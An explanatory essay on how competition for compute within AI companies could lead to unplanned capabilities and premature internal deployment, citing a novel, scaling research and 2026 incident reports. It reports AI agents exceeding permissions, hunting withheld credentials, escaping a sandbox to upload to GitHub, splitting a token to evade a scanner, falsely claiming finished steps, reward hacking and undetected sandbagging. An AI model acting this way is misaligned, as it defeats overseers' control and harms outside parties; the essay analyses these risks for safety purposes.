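# How competition for resources inside a company could create or release advanced AI by accident

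## The accident scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI company can build, use or release a powerful system by accident, in the sense that nobody meant any harm and nobody with the authority to stop it understood what the system could do. One possible cause is competition between teams for money, staff and computing power. A team that loses may have its project closed, and that threat gives it reasons to hurry, keep quiet about problems and promise more than its measurements support. This kind of accident is called an organisational accident because it results largely from how an organisation divides work, money and information.

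The clearest version of the scenario is in William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), which follows David Ryan, an engineer at a large internet company whose program ELOPe rewrites users' emails to make them more persuasive. The program works well, but according to Hertling's synopsis it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, which Ryan has hidden from the executives. A vice-president gives him two weeks to cut the load or lose the servers. The demand is reasonable. A 2014 review on the website Fourmilab explains that ELOPe is reducing the reserve capacity that keeps the company's ordinary email running.

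A few days before the deadline, still without a fix, Ryan stays up late and plants a hidden directive. It lets ELOPe read the company's internal mail and secretly alter any message that mentions the project, to help the project succeed. The project then receives thousands of servers (5,000 by Fourmilab's count, taken from other divisions), followed by specialists to improve the code. People who look too closely are locked out of their accounts or sent on pointless errands. An auditor who distrusts computers eventually assembles the evidence from paper printouts, which the program cannot edit.

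The story proves nothing about real companies. Hertling worked it out after a friend challenged him, over lunch, to describe how mere human programmers could ever bring about a human-level AI, so he had every reason to pick steps that lead smoothly to the next. Its use is as an illustration of a causal chain with five links:

1. A contested resource. ELOPe and the email service draw on the same servers.
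2. A team whose survival depends on results. Without the servers, Ryan's project is dead.
3. A skipped check. Ryan hides his change, so nobody reviews it.
4. Colleagues who do not know. The executives have never learned what the project costs, and the staff have no idea that a program is editing their mail.
5. A system more capable than its makers expected. Ryan wanted emails that would win an argument about servers. He did not foresee a program that would get critics out of the way.

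Each link is a claim about companies or AI systems that evidence can support or undermine. It also matters whether one link makes the next more likely. If the five were independent and each held half the time, all five would hold in about 3% of cases (0.5 to the fifth power). But a team struggling to survive is probably more likely to skip a check, and a team that has skipped one is probably more likely to keep quiet. If the first link holds half the time and each later link holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all five hold in about 20% of cases. These numbers are invented, and the gap between them only illustrates how much dependence between the links can matter.

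The novel's premise also makes the accident much easier, because ELOPe's one talent is persuading the people who allocate servers. A program that unexpectedly turned out to be good at chemistry would not increase its team's budget until somebody noticed the ability and used it to argue for more funding.

### Five terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. It corresponds to the servers in the novel because a chip running one team's experiment is unavailable to other teams.

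A training run is one continuous job in which software adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using either data or trial and reward. Small errors in the set-up can have large effects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recount how researchers at OpenAI, while tidying code, flipped the sign of the reward for a model they were training to write helpful, uplifting text. Nobody halted the run overnight, and the model began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text.

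An evaluation tests what a model can do, for example with a set of hacking exercises, or what it tends to do, for example with a task that leaves room to cheat. A good result is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write that standard tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to misbehave. They add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

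Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. In its earlier primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. It also found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could cover more than a public or commercial release. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026.

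Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers of the task did not intend. Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it proxy gaming, give the example of a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a spot where it could hit three of them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished, but still outscored an agent that simply raced. The danger for a team that must show results is that the score rises while the agent does the wrong thing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a test of agents on coding and command-line work, treats reward hacking as a key consideration in judging whether an agent is ready for deployment. It also describes the methods for measuring reward hacking as underdeveloped. Often, a language model reads the agent's reasoning afterwards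 and judges whether reward hacking occurred.

### What "accidental creation" can mean

The phrase covers three different outcomes, which ELOPe's story runs together.

A company's training run may produce a model with an unplanned capability, an ability that the developers neither aimed for nor predicted. The capability alone harms nobody. If an evaluation finds it before anyone uses the model, no accident has occurred.

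Premature deployment means putting a system to use, inside the company or in public, before the tests required for that decision are finished or before anyone has understood their results. Even a mediocre model with no surprising abilities can do damage if it has an ordinary flaw and enough people rely on it.

During internal use, an agent with legitimate access to the company's machines may also do something that its instructions or permissions rule out. The company may have measured every relevant ability correctly but misjudged what the agent would do with them. An example is the break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. Pistillo and colleagues write that 2026 brought the first series of real-world incidents of "bounded" loss of control, which all began in internal deployment and involved all the leading AI companies. "Bounded"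 is Apollo's term for events that could do great damage, including to national security, but that people can still contain. The definition is based on potential damage, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how much harm any one incident did.

Such acts can easily go unseen by any human. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of them. Many flags may well be trivial, but AI largely selects which ones people see.

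### Accidents, misuse and gambles

An accident is easy to distinguish from misuse, in which somebody sets out to do harm with an AI system, but harder to distinguish from deliberate risk-taking, in which leaders know of a danger and go ahead anyway.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort large-scale harms from AI by what the technology's creators expected. If the creators expected no major effect on society, the harm was "bigger than expected". Examples include a leak from a laboratory and an unforeseen new use of a research prototype. If they expected a large effect but no substantial risk, the harm was "worse than expected". If they foresaw the harm and tolerated it for profit or influence, they showed wilful indifference, and if they wanted the harm, the technology was a weapon. Accidents are the harms that were bigger or worse than expected.

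The word "creators" is a problem because it can cover people who know different things. Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group is responsible for the technology, and their first example of such a group is a company. Yet an engineer may expect trouble that the chief executive has never heard of. Critch and Russell partly recognise this when they write that employees who detect a risk may find it hard to change anything once the company is profiting from its present course. The same release could therefore count as an accident or as wilful indifference, depending on how far up the company a warning travelled. It seems more useful to ask what the person who made the decision knew, and whether they had deliberately avoided finding out.

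Ryan deceives his superiors on purpose, but only to save his project, and what follows horrifies him. The harm is an accident even though he broke the rules deliberately, so the question has to be whether he intended the harm.

Not everyone thinks accidents deserve the most attention. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) argued that deliberately malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault as well. His argument concerns how bad the worst case could be and doesn't establish which case is more common. The 2026 incidents that Pistillo and colleagues describe arose from the leading companies' own use of their systems.

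### Organisational risks and competitive races

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into four sources, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). They cite Yampolskiy for the division by cause but use some of the categories differently. Yampolskiy's "environment" covered events such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory, whereas their environmental category covers competition between companies and states. His "mistakes" were mostly faults in a system's design or in users' commands, while their accidental category covers the way an organisation handles hazards: its safety culture, procedures and openness to bad news.

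Hendrycks and colleagues set organisational risks apart from races because disasters also happen where competition is weak. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, when the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely died down. The Chernobyl nuclear plant was state-run. Anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The study questions in AI Safety Book's *Organizational Risks* attribute the Challenger disaster to organisational negligence, "not competition". Hendrycks and colleagues also adopt the contested claim of Charles Perrow, a sociologist of industrial accidents, that accidents in complex systems are inevitable.

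The cases do show that a disaster can happen without a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often organisations without rivals have disasters. They also don't show that the people involved were free of pressure. According to the same paper, NASA had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety, and a launch schedule can put as much pressure on an engineer as a competitor can.

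Two of the paper's examples show how little separates its categories of organisational risks and competition. Hendrycks and colleagues place Sverdlovsk, where a procedural failure and poor maintenance let anthrax out of a laboratory, under organisational risks. They place Bhopal, in India, under competition. Toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant there in 1984 and killed thousands, after the company had neglected maintenance and training to save money as profits fell. In both places people had let the safety equipment decay. The cases differ in where the pressure came from, and at Bhopal it took the form of a smaller budget for the plant.

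Rivalry between AI companies would affect a team in much the same way, through a release date, a spending cut or a threat to its share of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a company that spends less on information security because it is racing, and then has one of its systems leak. That accident belongs to both categories. In *Avogadro Corp* the pressure comes from another department's need for servers, not a rival company, but Ryan would have had the same two weeks if the vice-president had been worrying about a competitor.

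Automation strengthens the effect. Pistillo and colleagues cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that a process can speed up only as far as its slowest remaining part allows. Suppose a project takes ten days, including one day of human review. If AI agents cut the other nine days to one, the review still takes a day, but it now makes up half the schedule instead of a tenth. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A team whose compute depends on shipping before a rival therefore has a clear motive to cut human review first.

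## How a company can build a more capable system than it planned

Cutting human review does the most damage when a model can do something nobody expected. This can happen even though developers forecast a model's performance before training it, often accurately. They are best at forecasting its average error, and a small drop in that average can come with a large gain in what the model can do.

### What a scaling law predicts

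A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is its average error at this task. The less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and they call the formula for such a curve a scaling law. A common form is:

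loss = a × C^(−b) + c

C is the compute used for training. Developers estimate a, b and c by fitting the curve to small training runs. c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used, because no model can predict text perfectly.

The curve is shallow. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated an exponent b of about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute reduces the first term by only 11%. But the forecasts can be very accurate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting this formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but conceded that some abilities remained hard to forecast. On one reasoning task, for example, models had been getting worse as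 they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The formula has no term for any particular ability. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one token in 100,000 belongs to code for attacking software, and that a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 1. This lowers the average loss by 0.00001. The model may have become far better at writing attacks, but the change would be too small to notice on the curve.

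The formula also describes only the first stage of a model's development. Developers usually then train the model further by trial and reward, connect it to software tools and decide how long it may work on a problem. These steps all affect what the model can do, but C does not include them.

### Why small improvements can have large effects

Many useful or dangerous tasks require a long series of steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^50. Raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 60.5%.

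| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 692 steps |

A company that tested only the whole task would see an almost useless model followed by one that usually succeeds. It could easily miss the weaker model's ability, because a model with a 0.5% chance of success would fail all of 100 attempts about 60% of the time.

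By the same arithmetic, a company can make a system more capable without any training. If the 90% model detects each failed step and retries it once, its reliability per step rises to 99%, because both attempts fail only 1% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 60.5%. This optimistically assumes that the model detects its failures and doesn't repeat the same mistake on the second attempt.

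Real errors aren't independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided that effect. The table is therefore a poor forecast for any specific model, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a new ability.

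### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

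Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a long sum behaves like the 50-step task. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

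This explains the curves well, but it only partly helps a company that wants to avoid surprises. Someone attacking a computer gains nothing from an attack that nearly works. Giving partial credit would warn the company only if it had already thought of the ability and found a sensible way to score progress towards it.

Even then, the forecast may be wrong. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how performance at specific tasks changes with scale. They found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases, and found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

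By 2026 a shortage of hard tests had made the problem worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests, combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as earlier progress, depending on where the comparison began. The model's own score also had large error bars, because few of the benchmarks were difficult enough for it.

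Cybersecurity results for the same model show smooth progress on one task and abrupt progress on another. When asked to reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67. Opus 4.6 had originally turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do so very reliably. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and almost every success used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview stayed well ahead when Anthropic removed those flaws.

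Outside evaluators also found a large advance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, called the model a major advance in developing exploits, or ways to take advantage of a flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute described it as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. People who followed the field could have expected a model that was better at hacking in 2026, but it was harder to say how much better, which a company needs to know when it decides which safeguards to build.

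### What three models did in 2026

Mythos Preview's cyber abilities are the clearest case of a company building a capability it hadn't aimed for. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, and a model trained on a great deal of code has presumably seen plenty about security flaws. The abilities also may not have been a complete surprise. Early signs during training had already led Anthropic to expect a very strong model, and it introduced a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use it widely.

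That internal use began on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic announced this on 7 April, when it restricted the model to partners working on cyber defence. By then, its employees had been using versions of the model for six weeks, and some outside pilot users had also had access to early versions. Anthropic must have known about these abilities somewhat before the announcement, since it had to arrange the partnerships.

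More worryingly, early versions of the model edited files without permission and searched for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. One version was asked to stop a single evaluation and took down similar evaluations belonging to every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents and admitted that when it first deployed these versions internally, "we were not aware of the level of risk."

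The 24-hour review caught some problems, such as the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps when it hadn't, but missed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic gives several reasons. The automated tests couldn't easily imitate very long working sessions, and the worst acts were too rare to show up without a great many runs. A small group of testers also couldn't reproduce the variety of work that employees would give the model. The short deadline encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures.

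OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how a limited number of OpenAI employees were already using the model, under monitoring, when it behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI had wanted the model to be persistent, but hadn't planned for it to apply that persistence to getting past security barriers.

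During an internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the public benchmark's rules, which called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, had no permitted route to GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness and then uploaded the result.

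On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and reassembled them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that examined one action at a time. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before letting a limited group use it again, the company built tests from these incidents and added a monitor that followed the whole session.

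OpenAI knew about the GitHub upload soon after it happened, because it quickly closed the submission. According to a calculation in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, at least ten weeks passed before the company told the public, which puts the incident no later than about 11 May. The upload did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it, because other participants had seen the method before the company closed the submission, and a series of later record entries used it.

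OpenAI was looking for the dangerous ability in GPT-6 Astra. After November 2025, it had said it was planning as though every new model could reach "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches "Critical", the next level up, if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

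On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had drawn that conclusion only the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. Although this was a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached the level, OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

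OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

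Astra was therefore in training and use inside OpenAI before anyone there concluded that it might be Critical. The company's posts refer to "internal activities" and workloads, so it is hard to tell how many employees were using it as an everyday tool. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company at first concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest runs of training by trial and reward, leaving some training runs and other tool use unmonitored. After the August finding, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

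The Astra case is the most reassuring of these, because OpenAI identified the ability almost a month before it began releasing the model on 3 September. But evaluations can still understate what such a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. The company did not report evidence that Astra does this on its own.

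### Could anyone train such a model without noticing?

An obvious objection is that a frontier training run, which produces one of the world's most capable models, costs too much to happen unnoticed. It needs a large share of a company's chips for a long time. Somebody senior has to approve it, and leaders can stop or delay it. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of training by trial and reward until 28 August while it improved security. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model for similar reasons, according to Business Today's summary of a report by the news site Axios.

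This seems right, and it means a team is very unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch while its managers believe it is doing something else, which is the most literal form of accidental creation. Servers like those David Ryan hides in *Avogadro Corp* would be hard to conceal at the scale of a frontier training run.

A company can approve a training run without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. The compute bill is an even worse guide to the model's capabilities than the loss curve. Anthropic's leaders knew they were training Mythos Preview, and the company still misjudged the risk when it first gave the model to staff.

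A team can also make an existing model more capable for much less than it cost to build. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques such as further training and tool use. Most of them improved benchmark results by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and further training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. Those figures are old, and the largest reinforcement learning runs have since become big enough for OpenAI's leadership to pause them individually. Senior managers are more likely to miss the cheaper improvements.

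An ability may be harmless until the model has the tools to act on it. The AI Security Institute saw Mythos Preview carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. A model that can describe the same attack but can't reach a network poses a different risk. An engineer could give it network access by granting a permission, without a training run that someone would have to approve.

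Running time may be the easiest thing to add. Anthropic reports that when outside testers gave Mythos Preview simulated networks to attack, its performance was still improving at the token limit they had set. The testers reasonably expected it to do better with a higher limit. A team that lets a model work for longer than the testers did is therefore using a more capable system than the one they tested. The team may not realise this, because the model's name and parameters are the same.

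The objection thus doesn't rule out unplanned capability, because the people who approve a run can't foresee everything it produces. It also doesn't rule out agents that exceed their permissions. OpenAI planned its long-horizon model and knew that employees were using it, but the upload to GitHub still happened. The cost of a run doesn't prevent premature deployment either, since it doesn't ensure that anyone finishes the tests and could even create pressure to skip them. The objection is probably right that all these accidents have to start from a large model that the company built on purpose.

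### Why internal use should count as deployment

Employees were using Mythos Preview and the long-horizon model before their developers understood what those models might do. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, was concerned with this kind of situation and urged companies to extend their safety policies to internal use. Checks that apply only at public release come too late for any accident that begins inside the company.

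An internal model often has more opportunity to do damage than a public one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff use Mythos Preview widely for research, training models, security and developing safeguards. Members of the public normally can't use a chatbot to stop jobs on Anthropic's servers. Researchers also work with versions that lack the usual safeguards, because they need to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

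The harm can also spread outside the company. The day after OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident, it reported that its models, including an unreleased research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers. In most industries, product testing mainly puts the company's own staff at risk, but an AI agent that can get onto the internet can reach almost anyone.

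A better-behaved model can still pose more risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Employees gave a reliable model more access and checked its work less often, so its rare failures could do more damage.

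A serious argument against requiring companies to finish all release testing before employees can use a model is that they might find some problems only after release, when many more people would be relying on it. OpenAI found its long-horizon model's failures because it let a limited group use the model under monitoring, and it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Monitoring also uses chips that other teams would like to have. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

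However, the argument supports introducing models gradually more than it supports exempting internal use. OpenAI could learn from the long-horizon model's mistakes because access was limited, somebody was watching and the company was willing to pause. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before the model becomes more widely available as a coding agent. Anthropic's own 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour, which suggests that the restricted period matters at least as much as the initial test.

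Withholding a model from the public does not replace these precautions. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which also draws on the Axios report, describes debates at OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to release new models or keep them for internal use only. According to Business Today, Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Anthropic's employees kept using Mythos Preview heavily after the company decided against a general release.

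## How teams compete for a company's computing power

When employees use an unreleased model, they take up chips that another team could use to train the next model, test the current one or serve customers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026 that computing power for AI was "really acutely constrained". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a similar bottleneck that September in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The chain of events in *Avogadro Corp* starts with a contested resource, and real companies have one too. How dangerous this competition is depends on what a team has to do to get its share.

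### Who divides the compute

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described how the company divided its compute in a 2025 podcast interview with Matthew Berman, which Business Insider reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the products side, first decided with other senior leaders how much went to research and how much to products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects. From day to day, a small group found chips for new projects by looking for older ones that were winding down.

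OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune report (Kahn, 2024). Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in February 2026, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits". These accounts come from three different years, so the procedures may never all have existed at once.

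Google plans further ahead. Its cloud division, which rents computing power to outside customers, submits a plan, and Google weighs that plan alongside its own internal needs. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that anything the company then commits to a customer is "sacrosanct". He spends an hour a week on compute and has figures for how much each project and team uses.

On Microsoft's earnings call in January 2026, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that new chips go first to the company's own Copilot assistants and then to research and product development. Azure, its cloud business, gets the remainder. She was responding to an analyst who said investors were worried about Azure's growth, which was 39%. Hood said it would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the graphics chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Shareholders, as well as teams, can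 therefore put pressure on how a company divides its chips.

While Meta was building its Llama models, leaders from different parts of the business divided compute about once a month. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* reports that Joelle Pineau, who then ran Meta's research lab FAIR, admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and other teams.

No company has published its criteria for judging teams' requests, but executives' remarks give some idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants the mix of businesses that will earn the most from customers over time. For long-term bets such as quantum computing, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sets technical milestones and checks whether the team is reaching them. Researchers at Google say it helps to promise something that could go into the next version of Gemini, the company's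 main AI model.

None of these accounts mentions a team's testing record as a reason to give it more compute. But safety concerns sometimes delay a run that leaders have already approved, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. The risk of delay gives a team much more reason to pass the checks it knows about than to look for problems nobody has asked about.

### Researchers outside the main project

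In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a Google researcher, photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to work on the problem but concluded he would never get enough compute at Google, so he left and founded a company. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, includes several similar stories. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher outside Google, told Bloomberg that each of the company's AI chips "has three suitors".

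Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs until the company merged them in 2023, used to run a kind of market for computing power. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, and the price rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps some compute for individual researchers, but they get less whenever it trains a large model. In 2024, Dai said, one large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people abandoned their work.

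Dai said researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said some researchers at the top labs work on language models although their real interests lie elsewhere. They join the main project for compute and promotion, and they may get no chips at all if they stay out of it.

This supports the second link in the chain, a team whose survival depends on results. The evidence is somewhat weaker because most of the named critics have left Google, and several now run startups and have an interest in describing a startup as the better place to work. Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for sending compute to its most important priorities. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* again described researchers who couldn't get chips that Google was renting to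 outsiders, including its competitor Anthropic. It also included Pichai's reply that compute for frontier models is the company's "first priority". The researchers' complaint and Pichai's reply can both be accurate if most of the compute for frontier models goes to Gemini.

The Financial Times heard similar complaints about OpenAI from ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had requests refused, or received too little compute to find out whether an idea worked. One person said that for anyone outside the central teams "it becomes increasingly political". Too small a grant can be worse than a refusal, because the team may spend months on an inconclusive experiment and have nothing to show when it next asks for compute.

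The best-known case involves Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him said that leaders rejected his requests for compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of language model was more promising.

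Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects had started from researchers' own ideas. But the employees were complaining about how those resources were divided among researchers, which Chen's total doesn't show. A long-term project on language models would count towards that total without helping a researcher who works on something else. The Irish Times gives no figures from either side that would settle the matter.

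Later events suggest that the teams that received less computing power were right to worry. The same report said the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, felt neglected and short of resources. By September, Brockman was citing Sora as a project OpenAI had cancelled because it couldn't prioritize it over other work. He also said Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips. When one project is that large, a modest change in its needs can determine whether several small ones continue.

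The contest can also extend beyond the AI teams. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025) repeats a claim that Meta asked Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, to move $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, to Alexandr Wang's AI team. Meta disputes this.

### The promise of 20%

Safety researchers use the same chips as other teams. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members.

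Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount of computing power. It got a far smaller share in the quarterly budget, and leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

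Part of the trouble was that the promise was worded unclearly, and the same source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. If the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, the team would get 20 units a year and 80 in all. If it meant 5% a year, the team would get 20 units in all. OpenAI could also have given the team 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest of the 20 in the fourth. On that schedule, the team could have had 1% of the compute after ten months without being behind.

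The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew, because the promise was based on the compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If, hypothetically, capacity had doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, a steady 5 units a year would have fallen from 5% of the total to 0.6%. A fixed amount of compute that sounds generous when announced can become a minor budget item within a few years.

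When Leike left, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed, and said the team's access to compute had got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute.

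One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If the shortage began in November, the team lost its share because it lost its protector, and a company could prevent a repeat by making the share independent of any one person. If the shortage existed from the start, OpenAI had made a public promise without changing its quarterly process for allocating chips.

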